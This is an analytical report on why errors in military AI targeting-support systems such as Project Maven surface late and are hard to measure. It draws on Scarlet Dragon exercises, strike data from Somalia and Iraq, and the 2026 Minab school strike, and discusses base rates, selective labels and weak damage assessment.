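# Testing military AI decision-support before use when its errors surface late

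## How military decision-support AI is tested and why its errors surface late

A military decision-support system is software that gives commanders and their staffs information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for instance to calculate how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These systems detect vehicles and buildings in drone footage, merge reports from many sensors, propose and rank targets, and draft operational plans.

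Before fielding such a system, or releasing it to units for real use, an armed force needs to know how often it is wrong. Testers usually compare its output with known correct answers. This works well where mistakes show quickly, as when a traveller follows a bad route suggestion into a dead end. In targeting, many mistakes are late errors, which are wrong recommendations that are discovered only after someone has acted on them, if at all. An officer who approves a strike on a building that the software flagged as a weapons store may never learn what the building was.

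### What the systems do

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. In US practice, vetting means checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. Armed forces can use software at every step, mainly to process more satellite images, communications, audio and biometric records than people could.

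In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed military decision-support systems, most of them American, and sorted the advertised tasks into situational awareness, planning and prediction. Situational awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy forces, planning includes choosing artillery targets and the weapons to use on them, and prediction extends to forecasting the outcome of combat. Some systems also generate courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out a mission. A single product often combines several of these tasks. Palantir's AIP, for example, merges separate data streams and helps staff identify targets. Scale AI sells Donovan, a chatbot that customers can adapt to classified material.

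Unlike all of these, autonomous weapons select targets and apply force without human intervention once someone has activated them. The same detector could be part of an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system, but a test of the decision-support system also has to cover the person using it. A careful analyst may catch a false detection before it does harm, while a hurried one may pass it on because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A score for the software alone therefore doesn't measure how often the software and its users go wrong together. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that even calling these systems "support" assumes that their effect on the user is good.

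### From the test dataset to fielding

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. If a specification requires a detector to find 90 percent of armoured vehicles in clear daylight images, the detector can pass verification and still be of little use to a unit that works mostly at night.

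US practice has long split testing along similar lines. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system and mostly compares it with its technical requirements. In operational testing, ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions, and the results inform the decision to field it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional path for aircraft. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. It is fielded once it passes both.

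Developers of a machine-learning system start by collecting images or other records, which people then label ("tank", "bus"). The developers hold back a portion as the test dataset and train the model on the rest. Testers then run the model on the test dataset and count how often its labels match the human ones. The main US guide to these early steps is the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War).

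Next, engineers connect the model to the sensors, maps and message systems around it and test again, since a component that works alone may not work properly with others. User testing starts early and continues throughout. The guidebook recommends using representative troops to judge the quality of training, rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews. It also calls for testers to measure whether users' trust in a system matches its performance. Operational testing under mission conditions comes next, followed by fielding and then monitoring for drift, which is a loss of performance over time as inputs change.

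The guidebook calls the labels in the dataset "ground truth". The term ordinarily means what was really the case, for instance whether a building hit in an airstrike was a military site or, as in Minab, Iran, in 2026, a school. A label is only a reference standard, the best available substitute for ground truth, and testers score a system against it. If an analyst mistakenly labelled a picture of a warehouse as an arms depot, testers will mark a model correct for making the same mistake.

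A good average on the test dataset can also mislead. An aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude, so testers can measure some points and interpolate between them, and they know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. For many machine-learning models, testers have no theory for predicting the exceptions. A small change in the input can flip the output, and failures can be scattered between the tested points. The Department of Defense therefore advises testing average and worst-case performance separately, with testers actively searching for inputs that break the model. Unfamiliar surroundings are a common cause of failure. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to spot flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston and may do badly on images from Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

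The National Academies committee concluded that the clear division between developmental and operational testing, which had served most Air Force weapons for 70 years, does not work for AI. Models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data, so developers have to keep monitoring, retraining and retesting them after fielding. It also noted that the few Air Force examples of AI it knew of, such as Project Maven, had reached major programs only after those programs were in the field. The committee based its approach to continuous testing on the car industry, where some self-driving systems record moments when the software and the driver disagree and feed them back into training.

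That remedy works less well when errors surface late. A car's driver can see the road and will notice a wrong turn within seconds. But when a targeting analyst and a detector disagree about a roof seen from 5,000 metres, a recording of the disagreement doesn't show who was right. Monitoring can still detect that the images have changed since training, or that the model now flags twice as many buildings as last month, but somebody has to find out what was in the buildings to determine whether the flags are correct.

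### What a test score can establish

Even with perfect labels, a detector's score on a test dataset may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the flags staff see in use, because military objects are rare among the things it scans. Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings, 100 of them military, and a detector finds 90 percent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900. It would produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags would be correct.

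Testers call the 90 percent the detector's recall and the 15 percent its precision. Its accuracy, the share of all buildings that it classifies correctly, is 95 percent, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 99 percent. Precision depends heavily on the make-up of the test dataset. On a set of 1,000 buildings of which half are military, the same detector would produce 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, a precision of 95 percent. Its precision is higher there than in the district only because the base rate, the share of military buildings among all the buildings it examines, is higher.

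For nine in ten of its flags in the district to be right, the detector could raise only 10 false flags among the 9,900 civilian buildings. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 confirmed cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. If a detector's true error rate is p, its chance of making no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of roughly 3/n. A run of 100 cases with no errors is therefore still compatible with an error rate of 3 percent.

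The main difficulty is confirming the cases, because someone must know what the building in each of the 3,000 really was. The cases must also be independent and resemble those the unit will meet, so 3,000 pictures of the same air base would not be suitable. Developers can assemble such a collection for well-known types of aircraft or ship. For houses that an armed group uses as hideouts, the natural source of confirmed cases would be past operations, but the records from those are sparse.

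### What happens to the evidence after a strike

Feedback normally comes from battle damage assessment, an estimate made after a strike of what was hit and with what effect. It has a poor record. Diehl and Sloan (2005), in *Battle Damage Assessment*, quote the Pentagon's judgment that assessments in the 1991 Gulf War were "slow and inadequate", and report that operations in Afghanistan and Iraq again moved too fast for assessments to keep up. Diehl directed a Pentagon test program meant to fix the process. One persistent problem was that checking past targets required the same drones and aircraft that staff wanted for finding new ones. Some commanders had begun to accept a computer's prediction of the damage instead of waiting for a report based on observation.

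Even a prompt assessment tends to show whether the weapon hit its aim point and whether the target still functions, not whether the target recommendation was right. A bomb can land exactly where the crew aimed it, on a building that was never a military site. The New York Times reported from internal military documents that bombs hit their targets with great precision, but that the military's predictions of the danger to civilians often proved wrong.

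The strike makes the error harder to detect. It can kill the people who could have explained what the building was, and it buries or burns the contents. Rubble still holds evidence such as weapons, papers and human remains, but someone has to go and dig for it. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *In Search of Answers* analysed 228 US military investigations into alleged civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. The military had inspected the site in only 16 percent of them, The Intercept (2020) reported. Most strikes never prompt an official investigation.

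Aerial video is a weak substitute for investigation on the ground. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND Corporation assessment required by Congress, cites a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010 in which video-based damage assessment missed civilian casualties in 19 of the 21 cases where ground investigators had found them. RAND concluded that air campaigns have an "inherent" problem in detecting civilian harm. Until 2019, US commanders did not have to assess damage outside the target after a strike. The US military counted 21 civilian deaths in Syria that year, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118. The Pentagon later planned a shared data platform on civilian harm, but Pentagon components have since ended the funding and lost or reassigned many of the staff, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026).

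### The 2017 ground survey in Iraq

The best measure of how much this feedback misses comes from *The Uncounted* (2017), in which two outsiders, the journalist Azmat Khan and the researcher Anand Gopal, examined the US-led coalition's air war against the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq. They chose three areas in Nineveh province that Iraqi forces had recently retaken: the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They visited the site of every air strike in these areas from the period of ISIS control, 103 in all, whether or not anyone had alleged civilian deaths.

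They went door to door, with before-and-after satellite images to help them find every destroyed building. They excluded damage from ground combat and from residents who had torn down ISIS members' houses in revenge. At each site they interviewed witnesses and searched the debris for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS use. They also mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived, obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on as suspected ISIS sites, and checked each reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials. Because the Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, they gave the coordinates of all 103 sites to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's strike log. The analysts counted a site as a probable coalition strike if the log had an entry within 50 metres.

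| Strikes | Number | Killed civilians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's own data, all of Iraq | more than 14,000 | 89 | 0.6% (1 in 157) |
| Survey sites within 50 m of a logged strike | 30 | 6 (at least 21 deaths) | 20% |
| Survey sites within 600 m of a logged strike | 65 | 15 (at least 54 deaths) | 23% |

Khan and Gopal put the rate of deadly strikes at one in five, 31 times the official figure. The exact multiple is uncertain because they found only six deadly strikes out of 30. If those 30 are treated as a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent. The official figure also covers the whole country, and strikes on open ground would endanger fewer people than strikes on towns. Comparing deaths at the same sites avoids that objection. In an interview about their method in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan said that the coalition had acknowledged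 none of the 21 deaths from strikes within 50 metres of its own log entries. Gopal thought any geographic bias would make the survey's rate too low, because the coalition had better informants in Nineveh than in provinces such as Anbar.

A civilian death does not by itself mean the target was wrong. About a third of the strikes that killed civilians had an ISIS target close by. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find none, and many of these strikes appeared to rest on poor or outdated intelligence. That would make roughly one in ten of all the strikes surveyed a probable error of identification, not counting bombs on wrong buildings that were empty. The survey did not test any AI system, but the records are relevant because an armed force would turn to them to learn how a target-recommending system had performed.

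The coalition's bombing of two homes in Mosul in September 2015 shows how such records go wrong. The strike hit the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother and killed four members of the family. An intelligence source had apparently confused the house with a nearby compound that ISIS had once occupied. A drone then filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes over three days, and analysts judged that men opening a gate and the absence of women and children outdoors were consistent with an ISIS headquarters. On the day of the strike, the coalition published the video and described it as showing the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Within weeks, an internal review found that the coalition had probably killed civilians, but the case stayed out of the public count, and the coalition confirmed the strike only 15 months after it happened. By then, an equipment error had erased the drone footage.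 Anyone who built a test dataset from the published strike videos before the coalition confirmed the strike would have labelled the Razzo house a military target and counted it as an error if a detector classified the house as a home.

The log also had gaps. The nearest strike it listed to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, although the coalition had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant. "We see what we see from altitude," Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the US air forces in the region, told the reporters. He thought that finding the truth would require both the view from the air and people on the ground.

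Visiting a small random sample of strike sites can give a better estimate of the error rate than reviewing video of every strike. Suppose aircraft strike 1,000 targets and 50 of them, or 5 percent, are wrong. Inspectors who visit a random 100 sites will find about 5 of the errors, and the other 45 will remain recorded as successes. But 5 errors in 100 random visits suggest an error rate of around 5 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 11 percent. Now suppose that analysts instead review video of all 1,000 strikes, and that video reveals wrong targets as rarely as it revealed casualties in the Afghan cases, about one time in ten. They will also find about 5 errors, but they will record an error rate of 0.5 percent because they reviewed 1,000 strikes.

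### Recommendations that nobody acted on

Inspecting every struck site would still cover only the recommendations that someone acted on. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them on bail. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and a model's score on them may not hold for the rest.

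Suppose the detector flags 585 buildings in the district of 10,000, and analysts pass 80 of the 90 correct flags and only 5 of the 495 false ones. Aircraft strike those 85 buildings, and inspectors later confirm that 80 were military. The detector now seems to be right 94 percent of the time, but only 15 percent of its flags were correct. A commander who credited the software with the 94 percent might cut back on analysts, even though they removed 490 of the 495 false flags. The strikes also don't reveal the 10 military buildings that the detector missed or the 10 correct flags that the analysts rejected.

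This problem is worse for targeting than for the courts, because a court at least finds out whether the people it released came back. An armed force could reduce the gap by investigating a random sample of rejected flags and unflagged buildings by other means. That would require the same scarce drones and analysts that damage assessment already competes for, and would use them on buildings that nobody intends to strike.

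Errors in plans are especially hard to detect because a commander who receives three courses of action carries out at most one, and the others never have an observable outcome. If the chosen plan succeeds, a rejected one might have succeeded with fewer losses, and if it fails, it may still have been the best of the three, since chance and the enemy's choices also affect the result. Weather forecasters learn how good their methods are by comparing each day's forecast with the next day's weather over many years, but campaigns are few, and no two start from the same position.

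Testers can check an object detector against a dataset of right answers, but generated plans have no direct equivalent. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, accepts that "a simple accuracy score" cannot settle whether a system weighs military advantage properly against harm to civilians. He proposes invented scenarios instead, such as a command post near a school, where testers check whether the system offers a smaller munition or a different angle of attack. The proposal is sensible, though Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells both military AI and evaluations of it. Such scenarios can expose a system that overlooks the school. However, the standard for judging a plan is the opinion of the experts who wrote the scenario, and their agreement with the plan is no evidence that it would have worked. Testers could run the rival plans through a combat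 simulation, but the results would then depend on whether the simulation is valid. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

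## Project Maven: testing by exercise and by use in the field

Object detection is easier to score than planning, and the best-known American attempt at it is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017. Its engineers first built models to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. The program later produced the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows those detections on one map with other intelligence and is used to process targets from nomination to strike. The military tested the models and the platform mainly by using them, at first in live operations and later also in a series of army exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

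### First trials in live theatres

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved Project Maven in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of that year. Much of what outsiders know about its early performance comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and notes that the program's budget is classified and that reporters have failed for years to get its records through freedom-of-information requests.

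The team first had trouble establishing a reference standard. Manson told The Wire China that the team found years of archived drone video unusable and had to arrange a fresh supply. Military volunteers labelled the images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of commercial firms. Labelling is still a problem, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

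In December 2017 the team deployed its first model on video from ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven also reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, that month. The developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so the conditions there should have suited them. But special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it, Kraus writes. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, it flagged someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

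That find is evidence that the software could add something. Operators could confirm it on the spot, but nobody would have any memory of a person whom both the model and the screeners missed. The trial also took place in Somalia, where "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", as Manson writes in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The military has less reason to look for mistakes when they do it less harm.

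### What the accuracy figures measured

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed the earliest public accuracy figure, from a week after the combat trials began. Most of the other figures come from Manson's reporting. The best-known comparison with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

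| Conditions | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ScanEagle video, December 2017 | about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and building types | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | more than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First-generation models in new terrain | below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Philippines, after training on desert scenes | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
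| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tests reported in 2024 | about 60%, against 84% for army analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

The two earliest figures can both be true. Suppose footage contains 100 vehicles, and a model finds 80 of them but also flags 100 rocks and shadows. Its recall, the share of vehicles it found, is 80 percent, but its precision, the share of its detections that were vehicles, is 44 percent. The 2017 report used the word "accuracy" without saying which of these it meant.

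The collapse in the models' scores in the Philippines and Ukraine had more to do with the new surroundings than with how well the software worked at home. In the Philippines the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine the models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for battle damage assessment. Testers using desert footage could not have predicted how far the scores would fall, only warned that nobody had measured them elsewhere.

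Comparing the models with people was harder still, because the team had no baseline for human accuracy. Team members also argued that the comparison was unfair, because software can scan far more territory than analysts can, and analysts can then check what it finds. The 2024 comparison gives a baseline but no sample size or false-alarm rate, and it scores the software and the analysts separately.

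How the analysts and the model work together matters more than either score. The estimates below assume that both figures are recall and that the model and the analysts miss objects independently of each other. If analysts search every image themselves and use the model as a second check, together they will miss only 16 percent of the 40 percent that the model misses, and so find about 94 percent of the objects. If analysts look only at what the model flags, they will find 84 percent of the 60 percent that it detects, or about half of all objects, far fewer than the 84 percent they would find alone. Buyers usually want such software because there are too few analysts to search every image.

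The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure. Tech Brew still used the 2024 numbers in its coverage of the 2026 war with Iran. Developers have kept retraining the models, so the older figure of 60 percent may be well below what the system achieves now. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that models for recognising Chinese ships were less accurate than anyone would want, despite an enormous effort to collect data. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray can disrupt tracking.

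### The 2019 strike in Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed and that the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men in a van and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

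General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards the troops. Barakat told NPR (2023) that he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and didn't know Americans were nearby. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reported that the military had found no weapons but maintained that the men were combatants.

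After the first hits, the pilot thought he saw explosions coming from the van, which might have meant that it carried weapons, and he fired a rocket at the fleeing men. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reports that the Pentagon could not later confirm what caused the explosions, and that there is no record that it ever contacted Barakat. Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian harm, told NPR he would call the strike a misidentification. The Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

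Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and a tester would have recorded an impressive success. The dispute is about who was in the van, which object detection does not establish. A system that scored better on detection would therefore not have prevented the mistake, if it was one. It could even have led to more such mistakes by showing a commander more vehicles during a raid, when there was little time to find out who was in them.

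### How a Scarlet Dragon exercise runs

In 2020 the army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina whose units deploy at short notice, began testing Maven for targeting. In the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers rehearse the whole targeting sequence. They search for potential targets, identify and locate them, narrow the list to those they may lawfully strike, rank those targets, assign them to firing units and fire. The exercises begin with simple simulations and end with live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how developers, testers and evaluators took part alongside the soldiers in a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback.

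This arrangement reveals some errors quickly. For example, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. In a traditional program, that complaint might have waited for the next formal test.

Officers quote speed more often than any other measure. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile system hit it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports a general telling an audience that passing the target data from one system to the other took 743 minutes in that exercise and less than one minute by 2024. Bloomberg's account, reproduced in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), places the first strike on a summer evening and describes the target as a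 decommissioned tank. If the tank was inflatable, the exercise counted hitting it as a success, although in war an inflatable tank is a decoy and hitting one would be a failure.

The 743 minutes measured the handover of data, not the judgment about whether the target was right. An exercise is one of the few settings where testers could measure that judgment, because the organisers know where they put every practice target. They could count how many targets the system found, how many it missed and how often it mistook something else, such as a fuel truck or a farm building, for a target. Public accounts report times, staff numbers and decisions per hour, but not these counts. The corps may have them, since Probasco left out operational details as unsuitable for publication. She reports that General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged progress by how efficient targeting had become.

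Even a full set of counts from Fort Bragg would overstate the system's precision in a town, because a training range contains few innocent objects that look like targets. Organisers could make the test harder by adding civilian vehicles, decoys and houses in ordinary use, and by not telling the targeting staff which objects are targets. They would find it much harder to stage the sort of evidence that misled analysts about what people used the Razzo house in Mosul for.

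### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The most repeated claim about Maven also comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which many regard as the most efficient targeting cell in US history. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Army Times restated this as 20 soldiers handling the same workload. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency went further and said that the small team could "match and even exceed" the older one, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

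The comparison between the two cells has been repeated without new evidence. Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise, in June 2023. Her account doesn't define "performance", and it gives no number of targets, response time or error rate for either cell. The corps was also working in an exercise, while the 2003 cell worked in a real war against people who were hiding and shooting back.

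The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work either. "Benefitted from" could include people who supported the 2003 cell from elsewhere. The figure of 20 leaves out the people who label Maven's images and the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped build its software, so some of the labour has moved elsewhere.

The claim is believable for throughput, because software that replaces retyping and phone calls between incompatible systems can greatly reduce the number of people needed. It does not establish that the 20 people made equally good decisions. Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, including any second check.

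### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis, the most direct public attempt to find out what happened to civilians once Maven arrived. Airwars tracks alleged US strikes in Somalia, largely through local reports of harm. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven reached the country in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny, a news site, summarised the counts.

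| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but the evidence for that part is weaker. The published shares correspond to roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

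Maven could have contributed to the rise in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The Intercept (2020) quoted Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa at the time, as saying that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. A before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from the effect of these rule changes.

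The date is a doubtful dividing line because the looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period, and operators had disconnected Maven for some unknown part of the "after" period. The way the data were collected may also have changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If Airwars searched more or less thoroughly than the Bureau, the later count would be higher or lower for that reason alone.

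Official records would not settle the matter. In 2018 the US military's Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and judged two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The Intercept suggested that the command might be counting all men of military age as combatants. Counts of civilian deaths also miss some targeting errors. Airwars notes that a US strike in September 2016, before Maven arrived, killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

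Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a narrower conclusion than The Intercept's headline might suggest. The data support that conclusion, but they are also compatible with Maven having made each strike somewhat safer than it would otherwise have been under the looser rules. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. To separate its effect from that of the rules, an analyst could compare strikes supported by sites that had the software during that period with strikes made without it in the same weeks and under the same rules. That would require knowing which strikes used Maven, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

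### The case for learning in use

Officers and officials who favour early fielding argue that no laboratory could have supplied what Maven's developers needed. Their best example is Ukraine. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) recounts that after the Russian invasion in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe, gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the failing models, sometimes overnight. The training images included the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores began to recover, and by May the corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. According to Kraus, it passed on 267 on its busiest day.

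The retraining worked partly because analysts could see the right answers. They could label a column of tanks from above with little doubt, but not a house that may or may not be a headquarters. Using the system in the field can also weaken human review of its output. Kraus quotes an officer who described accepting the algorithm's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been right each time, or may have slipped into automation bias.

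Supporters also point to the harm that waiting can do. During the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed 10 civilians, and one member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if the military had deployed AI on its drone feeds sooner. The military could test that claim by running the models on its footage of the strike. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, calling the old way of working "the most risky course of action". He may be right, since people working without AI also bombed the wrong houses in Iraq, but comparing the risks requires error rates for work with and without AI.

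Use of the Maven Smart System has grown far beyond a trial. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. All US combatant commands use it, and in March the deputy secretary of defense ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget. Stanley said that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. An air strike hit the school in Minab during the same war.

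Large language models now let users query the data in ordinary language and help them develop courses of action, a task the US Air Force has tested in separate experiments. According to Manson, these models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, while staff's ability to cross-check the targets was eroding (GZERO Media, 2026).

Learning in use depends on someone telling the developers which recommendations were wrong. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut the civilian-harm staff who might do this and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. In Somalia, where Maven had one of its first trials, Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes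 in Somalia This Year* that the command has announced at least 104 air strikes there in 2026. The command may still assess civilian harm internally, but outsiders who want to repeat Shabibi's comparison for these strikes will have to rely on local reports.

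## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

At least one US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. A US target database still listed the building as a naval facility, and the staff who prepared that day's strikes used the Maven Smart System. Outsiders cannot trace most of the deaths in Somalia to a particular mistake, but they can come much closer with these. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the American side comes from unnamed officials.

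### From naval building to school

The school building once belonged to a base of Iran's paramilitary Revolutionary Guard. According to Wikipedia's *2026 Minab school attack*, satellite images show it inside the base's wall in 2013 and walled off from the base by September 2016. The new wall had three entrances, none with a military checkpoint. By 2018, painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings were visible from above, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school was also easy to find online.

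Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the air campaign, told Congress in May that the school building sat on an active cruise missile site, The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reported. Weapons at the neighboring base could have made the base a lawful target, but they would not have made the separately walled school one.

In 2019, at least one American analyst remarked that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility to a school, according to press reports cited in a letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026). But the analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database that staff use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

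That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it and is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. The stale Minab record was an example of a known problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

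### A target list built at speed

The US military prepares strikes on fixed sites such as bases well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the compound in Minab was probably on a list that Centcom had kept for decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck the targets. If something seems odd, they can ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab, and a reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to.

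Later steps add detail to a target but don't necessarily recheck what it is. Defense One (2026) describes how a specialist matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then use the plan to write orders for units. If the database has the wrong entry for a building, the munitions specialist can choose a suitable missile for it without noticing the error.

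Target vetting, the step meant to check the underlying intelligence, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

In the weeks before the attack, the military reportedly added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Erfan's summary of a Bloomberg investigation reports that staff used Maven to cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.

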